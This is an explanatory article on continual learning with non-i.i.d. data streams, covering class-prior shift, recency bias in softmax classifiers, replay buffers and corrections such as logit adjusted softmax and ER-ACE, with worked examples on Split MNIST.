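# Non-i.i.d. data streams in continual learning: what a model can know about the overall class distribution

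## Data streams, tasks and class distributions

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on data that arrives over time from a changing source. Examples include a diagnostic model that moves from one hospital to the next and an image classifier that has to learn new categories every few months. The best-known difficulty is forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier data after training on later data, which is severe in neural networks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes experiments from 1989 and 1990 in which simple networks trained on one set of data showed drastic losses after even brief training on a separate set.

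Classification poses a further difficulty. The model must assign each input x (such as an image) the correct label y from several classes, but a changing source often delivers only a few classes at a time. A model trained on those few has incomplete information about the class distribution it will eventually be tested on: which classes exist, how frequent each one is, and how inputs differ between classes. How much of this information it can have at a given moment depends on the order of the data and on what the model keeps.

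### What ordinary training assumes

Most supervised learning assumes that the training items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each pair (x, y) is drawn separately from one fixed distribution P. The items are identically distributed because P stays the same from the first item to the last, and independent because seeing one item doesn't help someone who already knows P predict the next.

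Training then means choosing the model f with the lowest average loss on the sample, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalises wrong predictions. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes this method, usually called empirical risk minimisation. It works because the average loss over a large i.i.d. sample is close to the average loss over P.

The same holds for pieces of the sample, so any large batch resembles the whole. If ten classes are equally frequent, a batch of 1,000 i.i.d. items contains 100 of each on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the count for any one class nearly always falls between 70 and 130. Even a batch of 100 lacks a given class only about once in 38,000 batches. Neural networks train on a long series of small batches, and because each batch roughly represents the dataset, each update moves the parameters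 in roughly the direction that the full dataset would. Earlier batches need no special handling, because later ones contain a similar mix of classes. Engineers who have the complete dataset on disk can ensure this by shuffling it.

### Streams, tasks and the three mixes

A stream is a sequence of labelled items (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … that the learner receives in order, usually once. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, use the word only for the sequence that actually occurred, not for the distribution it might have come from. This distinction is useful because a learner sees only the sequence, and the same items in another order make a different stream.

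A task is a stretch of the stream during which researchers treat the data distribution as fixed. Streams outside the laboratory have no such divisions. Korte and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can reasonably be described as locomotion, running or extending a leg, so where one task ends and another begins depends on the purpose of whoever divides the stream. Researchers then usually assume that the data are what Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call "locally iid", meaning that each pair (x, y) within task t is drawn independently from that task's distribution P_t. At the task boundary, the distribution changes to P_{t+1}. A batch of 1,000 examples from one task therefore approximates that task's distribution but may look nothing like the rest of the stream.

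Split MNIST is a small example that will do for most purposes. It divides MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two classes each, starting with the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Researchers still use this toy benchmark; *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) uses it for a class-incremental experiment, with the tasks in this order. Split MNIST also fits what *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) describes as the default scenario of the field, in which the tasks share no classes, the data are stationary within each task, and the changes are abrupt and usually announced.

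Suppose that every digit supplies the same number of images and that the learner has just finished task 2. Three sets of class frequencies now matter. The current mix is the class frequencies in the data arriving now, the cumulative mix is those in all the data so far, and the target mix is those in the data that will be used to evaluate the model.

| After task 2 | Digits 0 and 1 | Digits 2 and 3 | Digits 4 to 9 |
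|---|---|---|---|
| Current mix | 0 | 1/2 each | 0 |
| Cumulative mix | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 0 |
| Target mix (all ten digits) | 1/10 each | 1/10 each | 1/10 each |

Whoever designs the test chooses the target in the bottom row. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, evaluations usually give each task equal weight and cover the tasks trained on so far, or sometimes all tasks, including future ones. If the test covered only the tasks so far, the target after task 2 would be 1/4 for each of the digits 0 to 3. This matches the cumulative mix only because the classes are the same size. If the digits 0 and 1 had supplied 6,000 images each and the digits 2 and 3 only 2,000 each, the cumulative mix would be 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, while the current mix and both versions of the target would not change.

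### Three ways for the data to change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(y) is the class prior, the probability of a class before seeing the input. A mix is the list of these priors. The other factor, p(x|y), is the class-conditional distribution, which describes the inputs within a class.

A shift in class frequencies changes p(y) but not p(x|y). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diagnoses whose prevalence changes over the years while each disease continues to cause the same symptoms. Such a shift can still alter the right prediction for a given patient. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 5% of patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with the shadow has it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If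 half the patients have the disease, the probability is 90%.

The distribution of inputs within a class, p(x|y), can change while the class frequencies stay the same. In Rotated MNIST, another benchmark that Narayanan and colleagues used, every task contains all ten digits, but the rotation changes from 0 to 15, 30, 45 and then 60 degrees, so a 7 keeps its label but looks different.

When the labelling rule changes, the same input can get a different label. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The images themselves may be unchanged, so p(x) need not change. But relabelling moves images from one class to another, which changes both p(y) and p(x|y). It also makes old labelled examples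 misleading. Narayanan and colleagues note that when the rule differs between settings and the input does not reveal which setting it came from, no fixed function of the input can be right in all of them.

Papers name these changes inconsistently, so it is clearer to say which factor changed. "Label shift", "prior shift" and "prevalence shift" all mean a change in class frequencies, while "concept shift" has several meanings. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses "concept shift" for a virus that mutates and starts to cause different symptoms, which in the factorisation above is a change within a class. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, define the arrival of new classes as a drift in p(y) that leaves both p(x|y) and p(y|x) unchanged. The X-ray arithmetic shows that this cannot hold in general,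 because if two classes share some inputs, changing their frequencies changes p(y|x). It does hold where every input belongs to only one class, which is nearly true of digits and much less true of diagnoses.

In Split MNIST only p(y) changes, but the change is large, with eight of the ten classes at zero probability at any moment. The 2s in task 2 look like the 2s in the final test, and nothing the model learned earlier becomes false. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish changes that extend a problem from changes that contradict what came before, and argue that some forgetting is desirable after a contradiction. This argument doesn't justify forgetting in Split MNIST, because each new task only extends the problem.

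### What the model has to answer

The same stream can present an easier or harder problem, depending on what the model must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses this requirement to divide continual learning into three scenarios.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the identity of the task along with the input. In Split MNIST, for example, it is told that an image is from task 2 and must decide whether the digit is a 2 or a 3. A separate network for each task would prevent forgetting altogether, so the interesting problem is how to share what the tasks have in common. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same throughout and the model doesn't receive the task identity. In the usual Split MNIST version, it must decide whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, new classes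 arrive over time and the model must choose among all classes so far, again without the task identity. After task 5 of Split MNIST there are ten classes, so guessing scores 10%, compared with 50% for a two-way choice.

Under the even-or-odd question, 0 and 2 belong to the same class, so p(y) stays at one half for each class in every task and only the images within each class change. For example, the "even" class contains 0s at first and 2s later. The same images change only the class frequencies if the model has to identify each of the ten digits. Which factor of the factorisation changes, and therefore what the stream hides, depends on the question as well as the data. The class distribution matters most in class-incremental learning, because the model has to separate classes that never arrived together.

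### Streams without clear boundaries

In task-free learning, the learner receives no notice when the distribution changes. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018), which introduced the setting, observed that many methods rely on task boundaries to determine when to consolidate what they have learned. Despite the similar name, the setting has little to do with task-incremental learning, which is defined by what the model receives at test time rather than by how the training data change. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines the task-free setting so that the distribution may shift abruptly or gradually, without notice.

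Gradual change has a convenient formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, write the distribution at time t as a weighted sum of task distributions,

D_t = Σₖ αₖ(t) Dₖ,

with weights that add up to 1. If every weight is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary stream with hard boundaries. For smooth change they let each weight follow a bell curve centred on the middle of its task, rescaled so that the weights still sum to 1. Apply this to Split MNIST with a bell whose standard deviation is half the length of a task. In the middle of task 2, the digits 2 and 3 then make up about 39% of the data each, the digits 0, 1, 4 and 5 about 5% each, and the remaining four are almost absent.

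Other ways of blurring task boundaries hide different information from the learner. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) keeps 90% of each task's data and fills the rest from the other tasks. On Split MNIST, if the other digits share that tenth equally, the current mix in task 2 is 45% each for the digits 2 and 3 and 1.25% for every other digit, so the learner meets all ten classes in the first task. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) describes the i-Blurry design, which divides the classes into "disjoint" classes that arrive in turn and "blurry" classes that appear throughout in varying amounts. Its successor, Si-Blurry, also varies the number of classes per task at random, and is the main test bed in Park, Lee and Lee's *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026). The average number of different classes per batch, used in *New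 Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022), is a crude measure of how far a stream is from i.i.d. For batches of ten, it is about 6.5 for i.i.d. digits and just under 2 for Split MNIST.

All these streams break the "identically distributed" half of i.i.d. A stream can also break the other half. In the sticky stream, a simple mathematical model, the next item repeats the class of the last one with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a class afresh from a fixed distribution π:

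P(yₜ₊₁ = k | yₜ = j) = (1 − p)·1[k = j] + p·πₖ

The symbol 1[k = j] equals 1 when the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise, and p is a single number between 0 and 1. Given the class, the input is drawn from p(x|y). With p = 1 the stream is i.i.d. With p = 0.1 and ten equally frequent classes, the next item has the same class with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so runs of one class last about 11 items on average, and a stretch of 1,000 items contains only about 100 fresh draws. If the first class is also drawn from π, every position in the stream, taken by itself, has the class frequencies π, so the long-run mix stays the same even though neighbouring items tend to share a class.

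The most similar published stream is one that Lesort and colleagues call locally invariant, whose hidden context stays the same from one step to the next with a fixed probability α. If the context is the class and all ten classes are equally frequent, α is the 0.91 just computed. This dependence is weaker than in a sequence of separate tasks, because the influence of the current class shrinks by a factor of 1 − p at each step. At p = 0.1, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. For data from Markov chains more generally, *Markov Chain Gradient Descent in Hilbert Spaces* (2024) proves nearly optimal learning rates, with an extra factor that depends on how long the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

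### The classifier, its memory and its score

A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax. The network computes a score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

q(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which are positive and sum to 1. Raising one class's score therefore lowers every other class's probability. The standard training loss is cross-entropy, −log q(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Minimising it over a large i.i.d. sample pulls q(k|x) towards the true p(y|x) of that sample, class frequencies included, and when the sample is only the latest stretch of a stream the result is recency bias, a tendency to assign inputs to the classes trained on most recently.

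The most common remedy is a replay buffer, a limited store of past items that the learner mixes into later training. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses reservoir sampling to fill the buffer. The buffer stores every item until its M places are full; after that, the N-th item enters with probability M/N and replaces a randomly chosen stored item. Each of the N items so far then has the same chance, M/N, of being in the buffer, so the buffer is a small random sample of all the data so far. With 200 places, after task 2 of Split MNIST, it holds about 50 images of each of the digits 0 to 3. Narayanan and colleagues instead store five images per digit, so their buffer is balanced across the classes so far, regardless of how often each one appeared.

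Training with replay creates another set of class frequencies. If half of every batch in task 2 comes from the stream and half from a buffer that already matches the final cumulative mix, the digits 2 and 3 each make up 3/8 of the training data, and the digits 0 and 1 each make up 1/8. These frequencies match none of the rows in the table above.

As for the score, the ordinary error rate weights each class by its frequency in the test data. Class-balanced error computes the error rate for each class separately and averages the results with equal weight:

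(1/K) Σₖ P(prediction ≠ k | y = k)

The class-balanced error of a fixed classifier depends on p(x|y) but not on the class proportions, and it can differ greatly from the ordinary error. In the chest X-ray experiment of Narayanan and colleagues, tuberculosis was present in 5.5% of the test images from one hospital and 50% of those from another, so they reported balanced accuracy (one minus the class-balanced error). A classifier that always answers "no tuberculosis" would have an ordinary error of 5.5% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, but a class-balanced error of 50% at both.

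### What it means to know a class distribution

A learner cannot go back along the stream. As Korte and colleagues note, it can therefore access the past only through what it has retained in its parameters, in its context (the material a model takes in together with a query) or in an explicit buffer. Together, these make up the learner's state. Here, a model knows something about the class distribution if it can be worked out from the model's state alone, exactly or within a stated margin, whether or not the model uses it in its everyday predictions.

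The state a model keeps determines what can be inferred about the stream. After task 2 of Split MNIST, a list of the labels met so far, {0, 1, 2, 3}, shows which classes have appeared but not how often. A stream with equal numbers of each digit and a stream with 97% zeros produce the same list. Four counters, one per label, give the exact cumulative class frequencies but no information about what a 2 looks like. A reservoir buffer of 200 images gives approximate frequencies and some evidence about appearance. The network's weights may carry traces of all this information, but recovering it is a separate problem.

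Bagus and colleagues observe that storing every item and retraining whenever someone needs a decision would solve any continual-learning scenario, but that the time and memory required would grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. Most research rules this out by limiting memory. But even a learner that stores everything has received no image of a 4 by the end of task 2. Any information it has about the digits 4 to 9 came from outside the stream. For instance, a designer who gives a network ten output units has supplied the number of classes, and a network pretrained on other images may already have features that separate a 4 from a 9.

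## How recent class frequencies bias a classifier

A network with ten output units computes a score for every digit from the first image onwards, including digits that haven't appeared yet. Every training step changes all ten scores. While the current task contains only 2s and 3s, training lowers the scores of the other digits, which produces recency bias.

### One gradient step

For an item (x, y), the cross-entropy loss in terms of the scores is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to the score of class k is

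∂ℓ/∂zₖ = q(k|x) − 1[k = y],

or the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative. The score of the correct class therefore rises in proportion to 1 − q(y|x), while the score of every other class falls in proportion to the probability the model gave it. A class with no items in the batch receives only downward pushes.

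Suppose that at the start of task 2 in Split MNIST, without replay, a model gives each of the digits 0 to 3 a probability of 1/4 on every image, and training changes only the output biases, the constants added to each score. A batch with equal numbers of 2s and 3s then lowers the biases of 0 and 1 and raises those of 2 and 3, each by 1/4 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of each old digit drops from 25% to about 19% after one step and to under 5% after ten. The drop also affects images of 0s and 1s, because a bias applies to every input.

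The output weights have a similar effect. The score of class k is zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector of features from the layer before. If class k is absent, one step with learning rate η on an image with features h changes the class's score on another image, with features h′, by

−η q(k|x) (h·h′ + 1).

In many networks no feature can be negative. This is true, for example, of the network that Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, use for online continual learning. The product h·h′ is then never negative either, so the absent class loses score on every possible input, and loses most where the features overlap strongly with those of the new image. (The formula leaves out changes to the features themselves, which move too.)

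*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) tests this account directly. When the cross-entropy gradient could change the output weights of all classes, accuracy was much higher on the newest task and dropped sharply each time the task changed. Freezing the output weights of classes missing from the current task removed much of this bias.

The downward push on an absent class shrinks with its predicted probability but never reaches zero. Averaged over the training data, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias bₖ is the mean predicted probability of class k minus the share of class k in the data. Training can settle only when the two are equal, so the model's average prediction comes to match the class frequencies of the data it is training on.

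### The class prior inside the score

The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. If the training data have class frequencies πₖ, the probability that minimises cross-entropy is

p(k|x) ∝ p(x|k) πₖ,

so each score approximates log p(x|k) + log πₖ, plus a constant that is the same for all classes. The first term describes what the class looks like. The second is the class prior of the training data, and in a stream it changes whenever the mix changes.

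Suppose 95% of the training data come from a new class and 5% from an old one, and an input is ten times as likely under the old class as under the new one.

| | Old class | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood of the input, p(x∣y) | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the training data | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Product divided by the share | 10 | 1 |

The classifier predicts "new", with odds of 19 to 10. It predicts "new" for every input that is less than 19 times likelier under the old class. Here the new class's score is higher by log 19 − log 10, or about 0.64. Subtracting the log prior from each score reduces this lead by log 19, which puts the old class ahead by log 10 and changes the prediction to "old".

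The model in this example has lost no information about the old class. It still represents the input as looking ten times more like the old class, but a constant added to the score hides this. Some of the apparent forgetting in accuracy tables is of this kind, and researchers now study how much.

Replay weakens the bias but doesn't remove it, because new classes still dominate the training batches. In *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes. After a single pass through the stream, a network with plain replay assigned about 38% of the test images to the last ten classes, though only 10% belonged there. Without replay, the network assigned every test image to those ten classes. *Data-Distill-Net* (2025) reports a similar pattern on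 the ten-class CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. With plain replay, final accuracy was 83.4% on the last task and between 18% and 36% on the four earlier ones.

### Logit Adjusted Softmax

"Logit" is another word for the score zₖ. Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in 2021 for fixed datasets in which a few classes supply most of the items, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to streams. Their loss adds the log prior to each score during training:

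ℓ = −log [ exp(z_y + τ log π_y) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + τ log πₖ) ]

Training adds the log prior, log πₖ, to each score zₖ and fits the sum to the training data, including its class frequencies. Since log πₖ already accounts for those frequencies, zₖ is left to fit log p(x|k). At test time the model uses zₖ alone.

In the 95/5 example, suppose both classes start with equal scores. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each new item lowers the old class's score by 0.5 and each old item raises it by 0.5 (times the learning rate), so the average change per item is −0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45. With the adjustment, the probabilities inside the loss are 0.95 for the new class and 0.05 for the old one. Each new item then lowers the old class's score by only 0.05 and each old item raises it by 0.95, so the average change is zero.

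The temperature τ sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1 the loss removes exactly the estimated prior, and at τ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. Huang and colleagues found that increasing τ kept reducing forgetting, but accuracy was best near τ = 1.

Because the class mix changes without notice, Huang and colleagues estimate the priors by counting labels in a sliding window. The prior πₖ is the share of items in the last l training batches, both incoming and replayed, that belong to class k. By default l = 1, so the estimate uses only the current batch of 32 incoming and 32 replayed items. A class that is missing from the window gets πₖ = 0, so its term drops out of the sum and the step does not adjust its score. For such classes, the effect is much the same as freezing their weights.

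### The theorem and its condition

Huang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If each class's p(x|y) stays the same throughout the stream, a classifier that always picks the class with the largest p(x|y) has the lowest possible class-balanced error over the classes seen so far.

The reasoning is short. For a classifier f, class-balanced accuracy is

(1/K) Σₖ P(f(x) = k | y = k) = (1/K) ∫ p(x|f(x)) dx,

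because each input x contributes only to the class that f assigns it. The integral is as large as possible if f chooses the class with the largest p(x|k) at every x. Class frequencies don't appear anywhere in it, so the best classifier stays the same however the mix changes.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the prior doesn't help when only the inputs within classes change. In task 2 of the even-or-odd Split MNIST, for example, the current p(x|y) of the class "even" carries no information about 0s, and removing the prior can't restore it. For such streams, they define the ideal p(x|y) as the average over all periods so far, which they say a learner can't compute without access to past data. When class frequencies changed too, the method still helped correct for that change. In a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses that arrived at different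 times, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.5% with 500 stored items.

The theorem also does not cover training. It gives the best classifier when p(x|y) is known, but a network has to estimate p(x|y) from a single pass over the stream and a small buffer.

### Plain replay and ER-ACE as the two extremes

With τ = 0, the adjusted loss becomes plain replay. The opposite extreme leads to ER-ACE (Experience Replay with Asymmetric Cross-Entropy), an older method introduced in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*. In ER-ACE, the loss for replayed items includes all classes seen so far, as usual, while the loss for incoming items includes only the classes in the incoming batch. The gradient for an incoming item is still the probability minus the label for those classes, but it is zero for all others.

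To see the connection, rewrite the adjusted loss as

ℓ = log [ 1 + Σ_{k≠y} (πₖ/π_y)^τ exp(zₖ − z_y) ].

For an incoming item, an old class k is rarer than the correct class y, so πₖ/π_y is below 1. As τ grows, (πₖ/π_y)^τ shrinks towards zero and the old class drops out of the sum. Incoming classes as frequent as y have a ratio of 1, so they stay in the sum. ER-ACE is therefore the limit τ → ∞ for incoming items and τ = 0 for replayed ones.

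When a new class arrives, the network hasn't yet learned to separate it, so its images land among the feature clusters of old classes, and ordinary cross-entropy then moves the old clusters away. The original argument for ER-ACE was that it prevents this by shielding the old classes from incoming items. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, ER-ACE raised final accuracy over plain replay from 19.7% to 35.6% with the smallest buffer and from 38.7% to 52.2% with the largest. Randomly altering the training images achieved part of the largest-buffer gain without ER-ACE, raising plain replay to 49.4%, and it raised ER-ACE to 53.7%.

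The drawback is that the network learns to tell 2s from 0s only from replayed items, not from incoming 2s. The per-task accuracies in *Data-Distill-Net* are consistent with this. ER-ACE reached 33% to 53% on the four earlier tasks, well above plain replay, but only 40.0% on the last one. Huang and colleagues argue for a finite τ for this reason, since it weakens the competition between new and old classes without eliminating it.

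### What the correction gained

Huang and colleagues trained in a single pass over each stream, with equal numbers of incoming and replayed items per batch, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows final accuracy in percent. ImageNet is a large photograph collection, and the stream used 900 of its classes. TinyImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes, and iNaturalist contains 5,089 species, with very uneven numbers of images per species.

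| Stream | Stored items | Plain replay | Best other method | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 2,000 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 19.8 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| ImageNet, 90 tasks | 20,000 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 39.3 |
| iNaturalist, 26 tasks | 20,000 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

The adjusted loss performs much better than plain replay in every case, and it added about 7% to training time on CIFAR-100. Its lead over the best competitor is smaller and sometimes disappears. With 500 stored items on CIFAR-100, the two tied at 20.1%. On ImageNet, forgetting fell from 38.6 to 9.0 points.

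Another way to deal with the prior is to replay more old items until all classes are equally frequent in the mix. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored items, this reached 53.6%, compared with 55.3% for the adjusted loss and 45.4% for plain replay. The extra replay needs more computation as the number of old classes grows. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss, the standard remedy for uneven datasets, reached only 48.1%.

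The correction fails when the batch contains too few examples of the old classes. Without any replay, the terms for all old classes drop out of the loss, and the correction reached 48.4% on the five-task digit stream, compared with 91.7% with 500 stored images. On CIFAR-10, with one incoming and one replayed item per batch, it did slightly worse than plain replay, 36.9% against 39.3%. With 16 replayed items for each incoming one, it again did better than plain replay, 67.2% against 63.7%.

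### Why a crude estimate beat the better one

On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues replaced the window estimate with the actual joint label distribution of the stream and the replay buffer, which a learner normally couldn't know. Surprisingly, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 22.1%. It was 20.6% with random priors, 19.4% with no correction, and 22.7% with a version close to τ = ∞.

The window estimate works better than the other estimate, even though it measures class frequencies poorly. In the tenth task, half the training items come from ten new classes, so each new class has a true share of 1/20. If the other half comes evenly from 90 old classes, each has a share of 1/180. A batch with 32 replayed items then contains no items from a given old class about 70% of the time. The window estimate for that class is therefore usually zero and otherwise at least 1/64, almost three times the true share.

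Huang and colleagues conjecture that a model learning online responds more to the labels in its recent batches than to the overall distribution. The gradient argument makes this plausible. When the correction uses the true class shares, every item in a batch still lowers the scores of old classes missing from it, and only a later batch can offset this, whereas the window estimate leaves the scores of missing classes unchanged. Both versions balance on average, but only the window version comes close to balancing within each step. No experiment in the paper isolates this explanation. Either way, the good result doesn't show that the model has learned the class distribution, since it came from a correction that matched the batch.

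### Correcting the prior during or after training

Adding the log prior to the loss and subtracting it after training are equivalent for a classifier that fits p(y|x) exactly, but not for large networks that can fit every training item. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, point out that for a linear classifier on perfectly separable data, long enough gradient descent on the adjusted loss leads to the same classifier as ordinary cross-entropy. Training keeps enlarging the scores to drive the loss towards zero, while the log prior stays fixed. A correction of log 19, about 2.9, can reverse a score difference of 2 but not one of 200. In their analysis, changing the scores after training still works, provided that someone tunes the size of the change.

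Training rarely gets that far in a single pass through a stream, which favors the adjusted loss. When Huang and colleagues made 50 passes over each task with only 100 stored items, their method scored lower than ER-ACE, with 53.9% against 55.9% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% against 17.7% on CIFAR-100. Mor and Carmon's result could explain this, though neither paper tests the connection.

### How much of the error is only bias

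A correction after training can also measure how much accuracy is lost to recency bias. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, add a single number to the scores of all ten classes in the last task. They choose it so that the model's average predicted probability for that task equals the task's known share of the test, which is 10% for ten equal tasks. The shift can't change the model's ranking within the last task's classes or within the earlier classes, so any accuracy it recovers was lost to recency bias.

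They applied this to CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 500 stored items and 50 passes per task. ER-ACE beat plain replay by 12.8 points before the shift and by 0.3 points after it, so one added constant could supply almost all of ER-ACE's advantage in this setting. DER and DER++ still led by 4.8 and 5.7 points after the shift. Both methods store the model's scores with each old item and later train the model to reproduce them.

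Further experiments with DER++ show that the constant can repair some kinds of damage to the stored scores but not others. These scores cover all 100 classes, including classes that the model learned only after it stored the item. When Deng and colleagues stopped matching the scores of those later classes, accuracy fell by 14.9 points before the shift but only 1.8 after it. This change mainly let new classes score higher than old ones. When they instead kept all the stored values but swapped them among the wrong classes within each earlier task, accuracy fell by 4.3 points before the shift and 4.0 after it. The swap damaged the model's information about which old classes resemble one another, and no prior correction replaces that information.

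*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) describes another error that equal class frequencies do not remove. Even when replay gives old and new classes equal weight in every batch, many different boundaries separate the few stored items perfectly, and the one training finds may fit the full classes badly. The error is then in the estimate of p(x|y), not in the prior.

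### Equal frequencies, unequal treatment

Logit adjustment gives the same correction to any two classes with the same frequency. But the bias affects some old classes more than others that are equally frequent, so frequency is not its only cause.

Part of the difference comes from timing. In *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, Ma and Zhu (2026) keep a running total Q for each class. At every step they add 1 if the item belongs to the class and subtract 1 if it doesn't, then multiply by a number λ below 1, so that older items count for less. After the sequence A, A, B, B with λ = 0.9, Q is about −0.32 for A and +0.32 for B, although each class supplied two items. Ma and Zhu prove that if two classes have the same number of items, the one whose items came earlier never ends with the higher Q. Q is their own construction, so the theorem alone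 doesn't establish how networks behave. But they also measured networks trained with replay and found that the old classes with lower Q had lower recall (the model missed more of their images) and higher precision (when it did name the class, it was right more often), as one would expect if the scores for those classes were too low.

Ma and Zhu also reweight the competing classes in the loss, but by a power of Q instead of a frequency in the current batch. With 2,000 stored items on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, their best setting raised the final accuracy of plain replay from 42.4% to 47.6%. That setting used λ = 0.995, so an item's influence halves about every 138 steps, a much longer memory than the single batch that Huang and colleagues used. The training procedures differ too much for the two results to show which memory length is better. Accuracy also depends on the power, and at the highest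 one Ma and Zhu tried, it fell below 39%, worse than with no correction.

Old classes also differ in how much the new ones interfere with them. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, replayed the same number of items from every old class and still found large differences in forgetting between classes in every setting. In 12% of the training stages, the model largely forgot one class while another did slightly better than when the model first learned it. They use three quantities to predict the order of forgetting. One is the gradient from new items on an old class's output weights, the q(k|x) h of the single gradient step, which is larger for an old class that the model confuses with the new ones. The best single predictor was how much the gradient from a class's few stored items differs from the gradient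 of its full data, and their experiments suggest that interference from new classes increases this difference.

Lin and colleagues still treat bias towards current classes as the central problem, but their November 2026 method, DLER, estimates no priors. For incoming items, it trains the classifier using only the angle between the features and each class's weight vector, ignoring the vector's length and the bias term. For replayed items, it also uses the ordinary score, which includes both. Incoming items therefore can't raise the new classes' scores by lengthening their weight vectors or increasing their bias terms. They can still turn the weight vectors, and Lin and colleagues find that the angles are also prone to recency bias.

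### The training mix is not the target mix

All the frequency corrections above remove the mix that the model trained on. A learner can count this mix exactly, because it receives the labels and assembles the batches itself. What it should put in place of that mix depends on the test. The general rule, which *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) uses for models that adapt while in use, is to add

log (target share of class k) − log (training share of class k)

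to each score. Logit Adjusted Softmax leaves out the first term, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally frequent in the test or that only class-balanced error matters.

In the 95/5 example, suppose that 80% of the test items come from the new class. The input that is ten times likelier under the old class then has odds of 10 × 0.2 to 0.8, or 5 to 2, in favour of "old", so the correction still gives the right answer. If 95% of the test items come from the new class, the uncorrected answer "new" is right, and removing the prior raises the ordinary error rate. The labels in the stream are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which test it will face.

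*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also criticizes logit adjustment because it handles a known change in the priors but not an unknown one that continues during use. Its method estimates the likelihood ratio (10 to 1 in the example) and combines it with new priors as they change. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* instead keeps a running average of the model's predictions and lowers the scores of classes that the model predicts too often. The paper states that this average estimates the prior built into the model, not the true target prior. A high average for one class may come from a biased model or from a test stream that contains many items of that class, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

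## Telling apart classes that never appear together

Correcting the class prior only helps if the model can already tell the classes apart. In the 95/5 example, the corrected scores would have tied if the input had been equally likely under both classes. A model can easily fail to distinguish two classes from different tasks, because training never requires it to separate them.

### Two features and four classes

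Suppose every input has two features, u and v, and all items of a class are identical. Task 1 contains classes A and B, task 2 contains C and D, and all four are equally frequent.

| Class | Task | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Within either task, u alone determines the class. In task 1, v is always 0, so the weight on v gets no gradient from the data. In task 2, v is always 1 and acts as a bias. A learner that uses only u therefore scores 100% on both tasks if it is given each input's task. Without the task labels, it scores 50% over all four classes, because an input with u = 0 could be A or C, and one with u = 1 could be B or D.

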